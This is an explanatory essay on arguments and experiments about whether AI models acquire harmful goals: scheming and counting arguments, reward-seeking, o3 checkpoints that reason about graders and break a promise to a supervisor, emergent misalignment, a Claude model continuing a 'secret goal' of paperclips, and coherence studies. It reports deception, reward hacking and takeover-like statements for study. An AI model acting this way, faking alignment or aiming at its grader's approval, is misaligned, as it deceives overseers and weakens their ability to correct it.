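According to the strong version of the orthogonality thesis, harmful goals are likely by default, not merely possible. People usually support it with a counting argument. The LessWrong post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), whose author is wary of such arguments, gives a plain version. A superintelligent AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with our survival. Unless training strongly selects for those goals, the AI will probably end up with others.

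Barnett and colleagues summarize Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as arguing that AIs produced by anything like present training methods will have preferences very different from human ones. According to the book's website, an AI would steer toward something other than its training target because "there are many ways to perform well in training."

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked how likely training is to produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training or under observation in order to pursue hidden goals later. Such a model must understand that it is in training and know what training rewards. It must also care about what happens after the current training episode and conclude that scoring well now will bring it, or other AIs, more power later.

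Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each episode. A model that wants gold coins will score well, and so will one that wants the reward itself. A model that wants round gold things will also score well if coins are the only ones it encounters. These goals are all fairly specific. A schemer collects the coins only to get through training, so its goal can be almost anything long-term, such as having as many paperclips or staples as possible over all time. There are therefore "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of other kinds, and other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

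Carlsmith called this the strict counting argument and did not rely on it, because training may favor one kind of model even if other kinds are more numerous. Similarly, someone whose neighborhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one may still choose a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Carlsmith gave more weight to a "hazy" version. He argued that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He admitted that this version was "not especially principled".

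Carlsmith also described several pressures against scheming. A schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to pretend, and training may penalize that reasoning. Before a model understands its situation, training punishes long-term goals whenever they lead it to sacrifice reward. Pretending also may not protect the model's goal from further training. Carlsmith imagined stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for his favorite charity, while a machine keeps adjusting his brain to make him stack better. He might well end up obsessed with bricks or preferring a different charity. Katja Grace, another AI risk researcher, pointed out that once a model is pretending, any long-term goal produces the same behavior, so nothing in training keeps its particular goal from changing.

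Carlsmith's overall estimate, which he said came from his gut, was about 25%. It applied to a model somewhat more capable than a human, with coherent goals and an understanding of its situation, trained using pretraining and human feedback on long real-world tasks.

### What 992 addition problems show

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) parodied such arguments by using the same reasoning to conclude that neural networks can't learn to add.

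Their example comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems (10,000 × 10,000) and 19,999 possible answers (0 to 19,998). A function here is a complete table that gives an answer to each possible problem, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions, a number with about 430 million digits. The training problems fix 992 entries in the table and leave the other 99,999,008 free, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions get every training problem right.

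Only one of those functions adds every pair of numbers correctly. If training picked one at random, that function would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of answering each new problem correctly, so it would get about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million right. Actual networks do far better on sums they have never seen.

The same count implies that bigger networks should do worse on new data because they can represent more functions, but in practice wider networks usually do better. Networks can certainly represent functions that fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues searched for such networks and found some that were almost perfect on their training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training somehow avoids these networks, even though many of them are close to the one it found, which scored 98.5%.

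Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome equal probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The probability is undefined until we specify how to draw the chord, and the same is true of probabilities about a random goal.

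Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who used the addition example in his own essay that year, said more simply that the argument counts the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who helped introduce the modern idea of scheming in 2019, agreed that nobody should count functions but said he had never meant to. He was counting parameter settings (the possible values of all the network's weights) or computer programs. Many settings produce the same function, and a simple function is produced by far more settings than a complicated one.

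This is easier to see with programs. A program that memorizes the 992 training answers has to store them, which takes about 992 × log₂ 19,999, or 14,200 bits. Suppose a program that really adds takes 500 bits, and consider all programs that are 20,000 bits long. Any bit a program doesn't need can be 0 or 1 without changing what the program does, so each spare bit doubles the number of versions. The adding program has about 13,700 more spare bits than the memorizing one, so it has roughly 2^13,700 times as many versions. Counting this way, we would predict that the network will learn to add.

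Hubinger's reply defends the counting argument against the parody, but it doesn't show how common schemers are. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay tried to apply the reasoning to goals, arguing that "The goal is" takes fewer bits to write than "The goal is helpfulness", and that if the rest of the line contains random garbage, the garbage is the goal. This assumes that a network has something like a line where its goal goes. To apply the argument to real networks, its defenders would have to estimate what share of parameter settings leads to scheming, and how likely training is to reach those settings from where it starts. Nobody understands the parameter space well enough to do this effectively, as Hubinger agreed, so the argument still rests on a hunch that scheming is simple.

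In Belrose and Pope's view, talk of goals summarizes patterns in behavior, and a network learns many habits that different situations trigger. They imagined a hospital system that asks a language model for several plans for an operation, then uses a scoring program to choose the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. A person could call avoiding lawsuits the system's goal. But if the system examined vastly more plans, they expected it to find odd ones that fool the scoring program, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than a scheme to blackmail the hospital. Carlsmith also thought it quite likely that a model's goals would be a tangle of heuristics and impulses, although he did not rule out scheming.

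The critics' argument also has a gap. A network that has learned to add gets new sums right, but so would a schemer, because a schemer gives the right answer whenever it thinks somebody is checking. We therefore can't tell from good results on new test problems which kind of model we have. Another commenter gave the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training levels fixed this, because wanting the coin and wanting to go right then led to different actions. A schemer would fetch the coin wherever the developers put it, so moving the coin wouldn't distinguish it from an agent that wanted the coin.

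Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They gave some positive reasons, for instance that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer has to change its behavior drastically in response to a subtle cue. These reasons are suggestive but took up only a few sentences, and refuting one argument for scheming doesn't make scheming that improbable. Turner was more careful, claiming only that pretraining plus light training on human feedback would probably not produce a schemer. When a reader asked about very long reinforcement learning on tasks that reward real-world outcomes, he agreed that it could be a very bad idea and might well produce broad goals. Developers have since moved considerably closer to that kind of training.

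### Reward as a goal

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning methods typically involve "creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". He predicted that such a system, once clever enough, would seize control of the signal and hold it at its maximum, a failure known as wireheading. He concluded that reinforcement learning looked unpromising as a way to give an AI good values.

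Turner disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that people had confused what the training procedure does with what the trained system wants. In the simplest version of the method behind much language-model training, each attempt changes the weights by this rule:

θ ← θ + α · *R* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here θ stands for the weights, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the model gave to the action *a* that it took in situation *s*. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. α is a small constant chosen by the developers, and *R* is the reward, which controls how far the weights move.

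For example, a model might choose between two actions, with a single weight θ setting the probability of the first at 1/(1 + e^−θ). If that probability starts at 50%, α is 0.1 and the model tries the first action, a reward of 1 raises the probability to about 51%, a reward of 10 raises it to about 62%, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. The rewards need not be part of the model's input. Practical methods usually replace *R* with the reward minus the expected reward, so attempts that earn less than expected become less likely.

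Nothing in the rule gives the model a desire for *R*. If developers reward a system for eating pizza, it may come to like pizza rather than the reward. Turner would call it a reward optimizer only if it reliably preferred the reward without the pizza to the pizza without the reward.

Turner was right that Bostrom's conclusion does not follow from the mathematics, but his critics had fair replies. Bostrom had described methods in which a program learns to estimate the value of different situations and actions, and some systems search ahead for whatever scores best. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to methods like the rule above. A more basic reply is that the rule strengthens whatever led to the reward. If a model already predicts what the grader would rate highly, and this helps it score well, training will strengthen that tendency.

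In 2022 Turner thought reward-seeking was unlikely because a system early in its training would have no concept of reward. He later acknowledged that he had overlooked the fact that language models learn about reward, graders and reinforcement learning from text before their own reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, but still predicts that ordinary training will not make reward a model's highest priority.

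### Models that reason about their graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied how often o3, an OpenAI model that works through problems in writing before it answers, reasons about the tests and oversight it faces rather than the task itself. According to OpenAI, reasoning about tests and oversight increased in alignment tests, capability tests and games during part of o3's reinforcement learning on capabilities. Schoen and Nitishinskaya did not consider this harmful in itself. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a skeptical LessWrong essay, quotes their remark that successful reward hacking stayed very rare during the same part of training.

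Whether a model writes about its grader does not reliably show whether it acts on such thoughts. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behavior changed.

The researchers started with two copies of the same checkpoint, a snapshot of o3 saved partway through training. They trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and leadership preferred finishing the task. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only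 by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise close to 87% of the time. Reading that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep the promise nine times out of ten, even though the same set of documents reported that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. On this task, the model followed its beliefs about the grader over its beliefs about the company's leaders.

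Højmark and colleagues ran the same comparison on purely stylistic choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law tended to grow during training. The other parties' influence relative to one another changed comparatively little. The method also correctly identified which party a model favored when they had trained it to please one in particular. Training gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

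The o3 checkpoints came from before its safety training, so they are limited evidence about models in use. According to a discussion of the related experiment *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 scored lower than its earlier checkpoints. Safety training may have removed the tendency or only hidden it. The tendency also appears in Anthropic's models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an internal monitor picked up signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell.

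Bostrom was therefore partly right. Reinforcement learning can produce a model that aims at its grader's approval, although the method's definition doesn't guarantee it. The models in these experiments were also far from wireheading. They mostly tried to work out what would pass, and did that. The measurements don't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or, like a schemer, as a means to something else. Either way, developers have a practical problem. When the grader rewards the right thing, a model that wants approval behaves identically to one that wants to do what developers intend, so more training examples of that sort can't distinguish the two.

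### Characters learned from text

Chatbots seem a lot like people, and neither a random draw of goals nor a desire for reward explains why. A chatbot explaining why humans crave sugar may refer to "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), gives an explanation that many others had already sketched.

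A language model's goals start from pretraining. To predict the next line of a story in which David wants the same job as his friend Linda, a network has to track what David wants and what he is prepared to do. After training on a large part of everything people have written, it can portray an enormous range of characters, including real people, fictional people and robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and this is mostly who people are dealing with when they talk to a chatbot. On this account, a model's goals are largely the Assistant's goals, which the network assembled from characters it could already portray.

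Under this model, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. As a rough illustration, suppose that a network initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being a decent programmer and 1% to its being a malicious one. A decent programmer slips a security hole into a customer's code 1% of the time, and a malicious one does it 50% of the time. The developers then train the network on an example in which the Assistant does this. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises from 1% to 0.005/(0.0099 + 0.005), or about a third. The calculation captures the idea, though Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat all training as an exact calculation of this kind.

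Some of their evidence comes from inside the networks. Researchers can find patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as sarcasm or secrecy, and the same patterns become active for both human characters in ordinary text and the Assistant. Artificially strengthening a pattern makes the Assistant show the corresponding trait. Another pattern, which tracks how much a character resembles a helpful professional, exists before post-training. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns inherited from pretraining may be easier to find than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

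The paperclip maximizer also appears in the evidence that Marks and colleagues present. Researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". It then reasoned about how to keep this secret and gave the user an ordinary answer. Its training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips. The network represented the Assistant as an AI, so when the text called for a secret goal, it supplied the one that AIs have in stories. Some assistants early in post-training have also expressed a wish to take over the world to make paperclips. People invented the paperclip maximizer to illustrate a goal no human would have, and the story is now part of the human writing from which models learn what an AI is like. Marks and colleagues therefore suggest adding stories about admirable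 AIs to the training text.

### How narrow training spreads

The persona account best explains a surprising result. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then expressed a desire to harm people and take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Harmless traits spread the same way. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century.

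Both results make sense if the network learns from training what kind of character it is portraying. A person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to wish others harm, and a person who uses old bird names is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century. Other researchers examined the internal activity of versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment and found a pattern that controlled much of the bad behavior. The same pattern was active when the network processed quotations from morally questionable characters. The training seems to have activated a representation of such characters that the network had already learned.

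The persona account also explains why a small change in the request can prevent the spread. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the model still learns to write it but does not become broadly harmful. In the calculation above, a decent programmer and a malicious one would both do what the user asked, so the example would leave the odds at 99 to 1. Marks and colleagues compare this training to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

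Learning to cheat can have similar effects. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that learned reward hacking became more misaligned on prompts unlike those in their training. This matters more than the insecure code because any company that uses reinforcement learning may reward cheating by accident, whereas no company sets out to train a model to sabotage code. The persona explanation is that someone who cheats on tests is probably dishonest in other ways. Højmark and colleagues instead think the model has learned to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. Both explanations could be true of the same model, and both fit the finding that telling the model during training that the trick is acceptable reduces the harm. Doing so makes cheating look innocent, and it also closes the gap between what the developers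 asked for and what they rewarded.

### Agency outside the character

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant accounts for everything a model does, and they describe a range of views about the network that runs it. At one end, the network is a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, which has inscrutable aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, the network is more like an operating system that runs a simulation, and it has no goals of its own, although the Assistant it simulates does.

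An intermediate possibility is that post-training might build a simple mechanism for choosing characters. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, for example, it could learn to switch to whichever character holds a given user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if none of the characters wanted to. A character could also be part of a story in which it changes for the worse, such as one about an honest man who gradually becomes corrupt.

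There are good reasons to expect a language model's goals to come mostly from the characters it has learned to portray. Training tends to reuse what a network can already do, and post-training mostly rewards things that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly say. But reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behavior without any characters to draw on, since networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without seeing any human games. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of post-training will create more opportunity for this to happen in language models too. Post-training grew a great deal during 2025, but their impression was that the persona account remained at least as good a guide to models' behavior.

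Experiments give mixed evidence about whether a hidden agent is always at work in the network. Outside the chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 went back to continuing documents. Given a bare request for a poem about cats, it treated the sentence as part of a data file and completed the file, which counts against such an agent. But in another test, a user's message announced a coin flip that would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 liked and one it strongly disliked, and broke off before the result. When the network continued the user's message, it wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The network had shown no such preference before post-training. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

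### Whether orthogonality applies to language models

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Free University of Brussels (VUB), goes further than any of these researchers and argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to language models. He has one argument about what the models do by default and another about what kinds of intelligence are possible.

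The first argument starts from the text that language models are trained on. People mostly write things that their readers will find acceptable, so a network that learns to predict their words learns their values along with their knowledge. Given the opening "Killing innocent people is", a language model will continue with something like "morally wrong" and practically never with "a type of motor sport". If someone asks it to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, it will propose machinery and materials. Heylighen puts the probability that it will suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero, because the idea is so foreign to what people consider a sensible plan.

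Much of this is persuasive as an account of the goals a language model has by default. It gives a concrete reason to reject the idea that those goals are a random draw from all possible goals, and it agrees with the persona account. But human writing also contains fraudsters, tyrants and murderous robots. Heylighen makes a brief exception for models trained on commentaries about the paperclip story, and Claude Opus 4's secret goal suggests that the exception is real. He also says little about reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer grades, where the standard doesn't come from human writing. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise even though it had learned from the same sort of human writing as any other language model.

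The argument fails to refute the thesis, which requires only that a capable system could have bad goals. The insecure-code experiments came close to demonstrating this possibility. After some additional training on a narrow task, a model kept its general knowledge and fluency but expressed a wish to harm people. Its intelligence and values had come from the same text, yet researchers could change its values while leaving its intelligence largely intact. Bostrom had made the same point to Yudkowsky in 1998 about clever, wicked humans.

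Heylighen's second argument concerns what is possible. A real agent can't examine every consequence of every action. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible versions. The difficulty of deciding what to ignore is called the frame problem. Living things solve it with values, which direct their attention to what matters, such as food or a cracking twig. Heylighen concludes that an intelligence cut off from such values, with only a single score to maximize, would be hopelessly lost among the possibilities.

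This argument rules out a machine that calculates the best of all possible actions in a world as complicated as ours. But an agent can recognize what is relevant without having decent aims, just as a burglar notices the same things about a door as a locksmith. Chess programs became far better than any human without examining 10^88 sequences, because they learned which moves deserve attention, and their only goal was to win. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts depend on the particular problem and don't carry over easily to the open world. That may explain why general-purpose AI had to learn from human text, but it doesn't show that a system that has learned what is relevant must also keep the values of the people it learned from.

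Heylighen himself explains how a language model could lose the values it learned from text. He writes that the harder developers push a system to maximize one measure, the more likely it is to turn to reward hacking and neglect those values. He thinks forcing a single measure on a model would be a bad idea, partly because it would make the model less flexible and so less intelligent. Developers who use reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks already apply some of that pressure because it makes their models more capable.

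## Whether AI systems pursue a single goal consistently

A model with bad goals might do little harm if it pursued them only occasionally. The classic argument therefore also depends on its second step, that a capable AI will act as a utility maximizer. Theorists expected this long before there were general-purpose systems to observe, mainly because of decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice.

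### Money pumps

Yudkowsky's tutorial *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a person who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He starts with a slice of mushroom pizza, pays one cent to swap it for pineapple, then swaps for free to onion and again to mushroom. He ends up with the same slice and one cent less, and a trader could repeat these swaps until the person's money ran out. Philosophers call this a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses money pumps to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational.

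Arbital's *Coherence theorems* describes a general pattern in which an agent either makes choices that are consistent in some particular way or incurs some particular penalty. An agent that always avoids the penalty in the pizza example must rank its options without cycles. If it also treats gambles consistently, we can assign a number *u*(*x*) to each outcome *x* so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value, Σ *p*(*x*) *u*(*x*). Treating gambles consistently means, for instance, that someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a 50% chance of tea to a 50% chance of coffee if the other 50% is the same in both cases.

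The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI in 2008. In a summary of the philosopher Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Riley Harris divided the argument into three claims: that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict how an agent that maximizes expected utility will behave. Bales concluded that the argument fails.

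The second claim is weaker than it looks. As *There are no coherence theorems* points out, the famous theorems say that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. They don't show that an agent that violates the axioms can be exploited. That requires separate money-pump arguments, which may not work for every axiom. Completeness, for example, requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or value them exactly equally. A woman might have no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still have none after the Paris employer adds $100 to its offer. A trader could try to make her lose the $100 by getting her to swap the better Paris offer for Rome, and then Rome for the original Paris offer. But she can't be exploited if she refuses any offer worse than one she has already given up, even though no single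 score describes her preferences.

The third claim has a different problem, which the research group AI Impacts credits to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. For any behavior, we can write a utility function that rates that exact history above every other. A robot that twitches aimlessly all day maximizes a function that assigns 1 to that series of twitches and 0 to anything else. So knowing that an agent maximizes some utility function doesn't help us predict what it will do unless we also know something about the function.

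Money pump arguments show that an agent with cyclic preferences can be led to pay for a series of trades that returns it to where it started. A company would probably repair an agent that kept doing this, but the repaired agent wouldn't necessarily have a single goal or care about anything beyond the trades immediately available to it.

### Grace's objection

Companies also have a commercial reason to build AI systems that pursue goals, since a customer can then state an objective and leave the planning to the system. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepted this but doubted that customers would pay for the dangerous kind, a utility maximizer, which would try to control anything that could affect its score. A system can instead reliably push toward an outcome in ordinary circumstances without taking every opportunity to bring it about. Grace called such systems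 pseudo-agents and pointed out that every real agent is one, because nobody can compute the best possible action.

Grace imagined a range of thermostats that go to increasing lengths to control the temperature. A simple one switches the heating on and off, and a better one also opens and closes the windows. Far along the range, a system upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees. Humans are far enough along the range to be alarming, but Grace thought many useful systems could stay well short of them. She imagined a machine with a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", that together tidy a house. It would never search for a strange new way to tidy a house, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent.

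Her economic argument starts from the classic premise that maximizers tend to do terrible things whenever their goal is slightly wrong. If so, they will also cause many smaller problems for the people who buy them, and customers should prefer a system that does most of what they want with tolerable side effects. She observed that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expected the market to produce more agency than would be good for society, because some of the side effects affect people other than the buyers, but she saw no reason to expect an extreme amount.

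Grace also questioned whether an inconsistent system that tried to repair itself would become a maximizer. In her example, a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Its preferences still form a cycle, because it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas, oranges and pears equally, and prefers pears to apples. Grace guessed that most repairs would work better than this one. She argued that pressure toward consistency has a finite strength, and that nobody had measured whether it was strong enough to produce a dangerous agent.

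She described how the world might look if she were right. In one version, most customers want systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which transform an input and don't try to bring anything about. This version now looks less accurate, since companies sell agents that work through long jobs by themselves. In another version, AI systems trade stocks, direct traffic and try to make Walmart profitable. They plan and forecast competently, but they don't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because they are only behaving like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable. Current agents fit this description quite well, although they are more inventive than her tidying machine. For example, a model that gets a high score by writing a special case for one failing test is using a method its developers did not intend.

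### Amodei's criticism and the replies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised a related objection in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). As he described the pessimists' usual argument, a model trained to achieve many different goals in many environments learns that gaining power helps with most of them, generalizes this lesson, and eventually applies it to the real world. Amodei thought the argument relied on a hidden assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a "clean, consequentialist manner", meaning that they choose actions purely for their results.

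Anthropic's researchers had instead found models to be much more psychologically complex, with a wide range of humanlike motivations from the personas they learned in pretraining. Amodei added that post-training can teach a model how to carry out a task as well as what to achieve. A model that has learned an acceptable way to do a job doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone, which is the step where power-seeking is supposed to arise. He still defended a more moderate version of the argument for AI risk.

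MIRI replied that Amodei had repeated a common misconception, and quoted Yudkowsky as saying, "The number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything." Yudkowsky explained that writers gave their imagined superintelligence one goal to make the mechanics easier to explain. He said the result would be the same if it scored 2 for each paperclip, 3 for each staple and 1,000 for each giant mechanical clock, plus a hundred more terms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted this reply in *On The Adolescence of Technology* and called Amodei's description a clear strawman. He also quoted Harlan Stewart, who objected that Amodei never said which critics he was describing.

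Simple arithmetic supports Yudkowsky. Suppose an agent scores 2 points per paperclip, 3 per staple and 1,000 per giant clock, and a kilogram of steel makes 1,000 paperclips or 20,000 staples, while a clock takes a ton. A kilogram is then worth 2,000 points as paperclips, 60,000 as staples and 1 as part of a clock. An agent that maximizes the total will make only staples, so it behaves as if it had one goal despite having three. Yudkowsky had in mind scores that level off as the agent makes more of each item, in which case it would make some of each but still have a use for all the steel.

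The single goal that Amodei criticized was already in Bostrom's 2003 paper, which described a superintelligence with only one goal and recommended building a superintelligence with a clearly identified top goal. Adding staples doesn't answer the other half of Amodei's criticism, because the agent in the calculation still maximizes its score in the clean, consequentialist way that he doubted. Mowshowitz responded to this half by arguing that an agent guided by virtues or rules would also usually find it good to become more powerful. He also thought that psychological complexity is a way of coping with limited abilities, so a sufficiently advanced AI would "get over it" and act optimally, as people do when they master a narrow field.

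*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, similarly predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will be ruthless by default, despite what we observe in humans and language models. Such forecasts concern systems that nobody has built, so the mild behavior of present models can't refute them, but it doesn't support them either. Researchers can at least check whether models' failures become more consistent as the models improve.

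### How the "Hot Mess" study measured inconsistency

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from a research fellowship run by Anthropic, examined whether advanced AI would fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. The phrase comes from a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher and the study's senior author, who proposed that entities behave less coherently as they become more intelligent.

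The researchers gave a model the same question many times, usually 30, and separated its error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. The total error is the squared bias plus the variance, and error-incoherence is the variance divided by that total. A value of 0 means that every attempt goes wrong in the same way. For a whole set of questions, the researchers divided the sum of the variances by the sum of the total errors.

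Programming tasks are the simplest example. An agent tries to repair a program, and automatic tests check the result. If a test passes in a fraction *p* of the attempts, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). For a single test, error-incoherence, which is variance divided by error, therefore equals the pass rate. A test that passes in 24 of 30 attempts has an error of 0.20, made up of a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 0.80.

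For multiple-choice questions, the main measure of error was cross-entropy, the same −log *p* penalty that developers use in pretraining. Let *f* be the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers in one attempt, *c* the right answer, and *y* a distribution that puts all the probability on *c*. Then

E[−log *f*(*c*)] = *D*(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + E[*D*(*f̄* ‖ *f*)]

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The average *f̄* is a geometric mean across attempts, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The first term on the right takes the place of squared bias and the second takes the place of variance. Hägele and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which squares the differences between the probabilities and the right answer, and found the same general patterns.

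Error-incoherence was not computed from a plain count of right and wrong answers, because bias and variance don't always add up to the total error in such a count. When a model's usual answer is wrong, variance can reduce the number of mistakes but can't increase it.

Error-incoherence describes what a model's errors are like, whatever their number. Two invented models illustrate the difference:

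| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Model B has higher error-incoherence than model A, although its total error is an eighth of A's and its variance is also lower. It scores higher because it has lost nearly all its bias but only some of its variance.

### Results by reasoning length and model size

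The main models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family with public weights. They answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA test and general-knowledge questions from the MMLU test. They also repaired real software in SWE-bench and answered questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being switched off. All were leading or widely used in the summer of 2025, but much more capable models have since replaced them.

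Longer reasoning went with higher error-incoherence on every kind of task. The researchers sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and variance accounted for more of the error on questions with longer reasoning. On SWE-bench they counted actions instead and saw the same trend, which was steep for o3-mini and shallow for o4-mini. In one of the most variable cases, Sonnet 4 switched on almost every attempt between two opposite answers to a question about disconnection.

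Models think longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain why longer reasoning goes with more inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence. This is the study's most convincing result, because the question's difficulty is the same in both groups. It doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency, since a model may keep reasoning because an attempt has already become confused.

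Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the model used the extra reasoning to catch its own mistakes. Averaging several attempts helped more. In a test with o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging four of model B's attempts would reduce its variance from 0.04 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 0.80 to 0.50. But averaging can't undo an irreversible action, such as an agent deleting a database.

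The results by model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy MMLU questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than size did.

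Two other lines of evidence pointed more clearly toward greater inconsistency. In one, researchers trained small networks, with between about 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. In the other, Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey, five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entries that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence with the second. Because the survey records only the opinions of eleven people, it deserves much less weight than the experiments.

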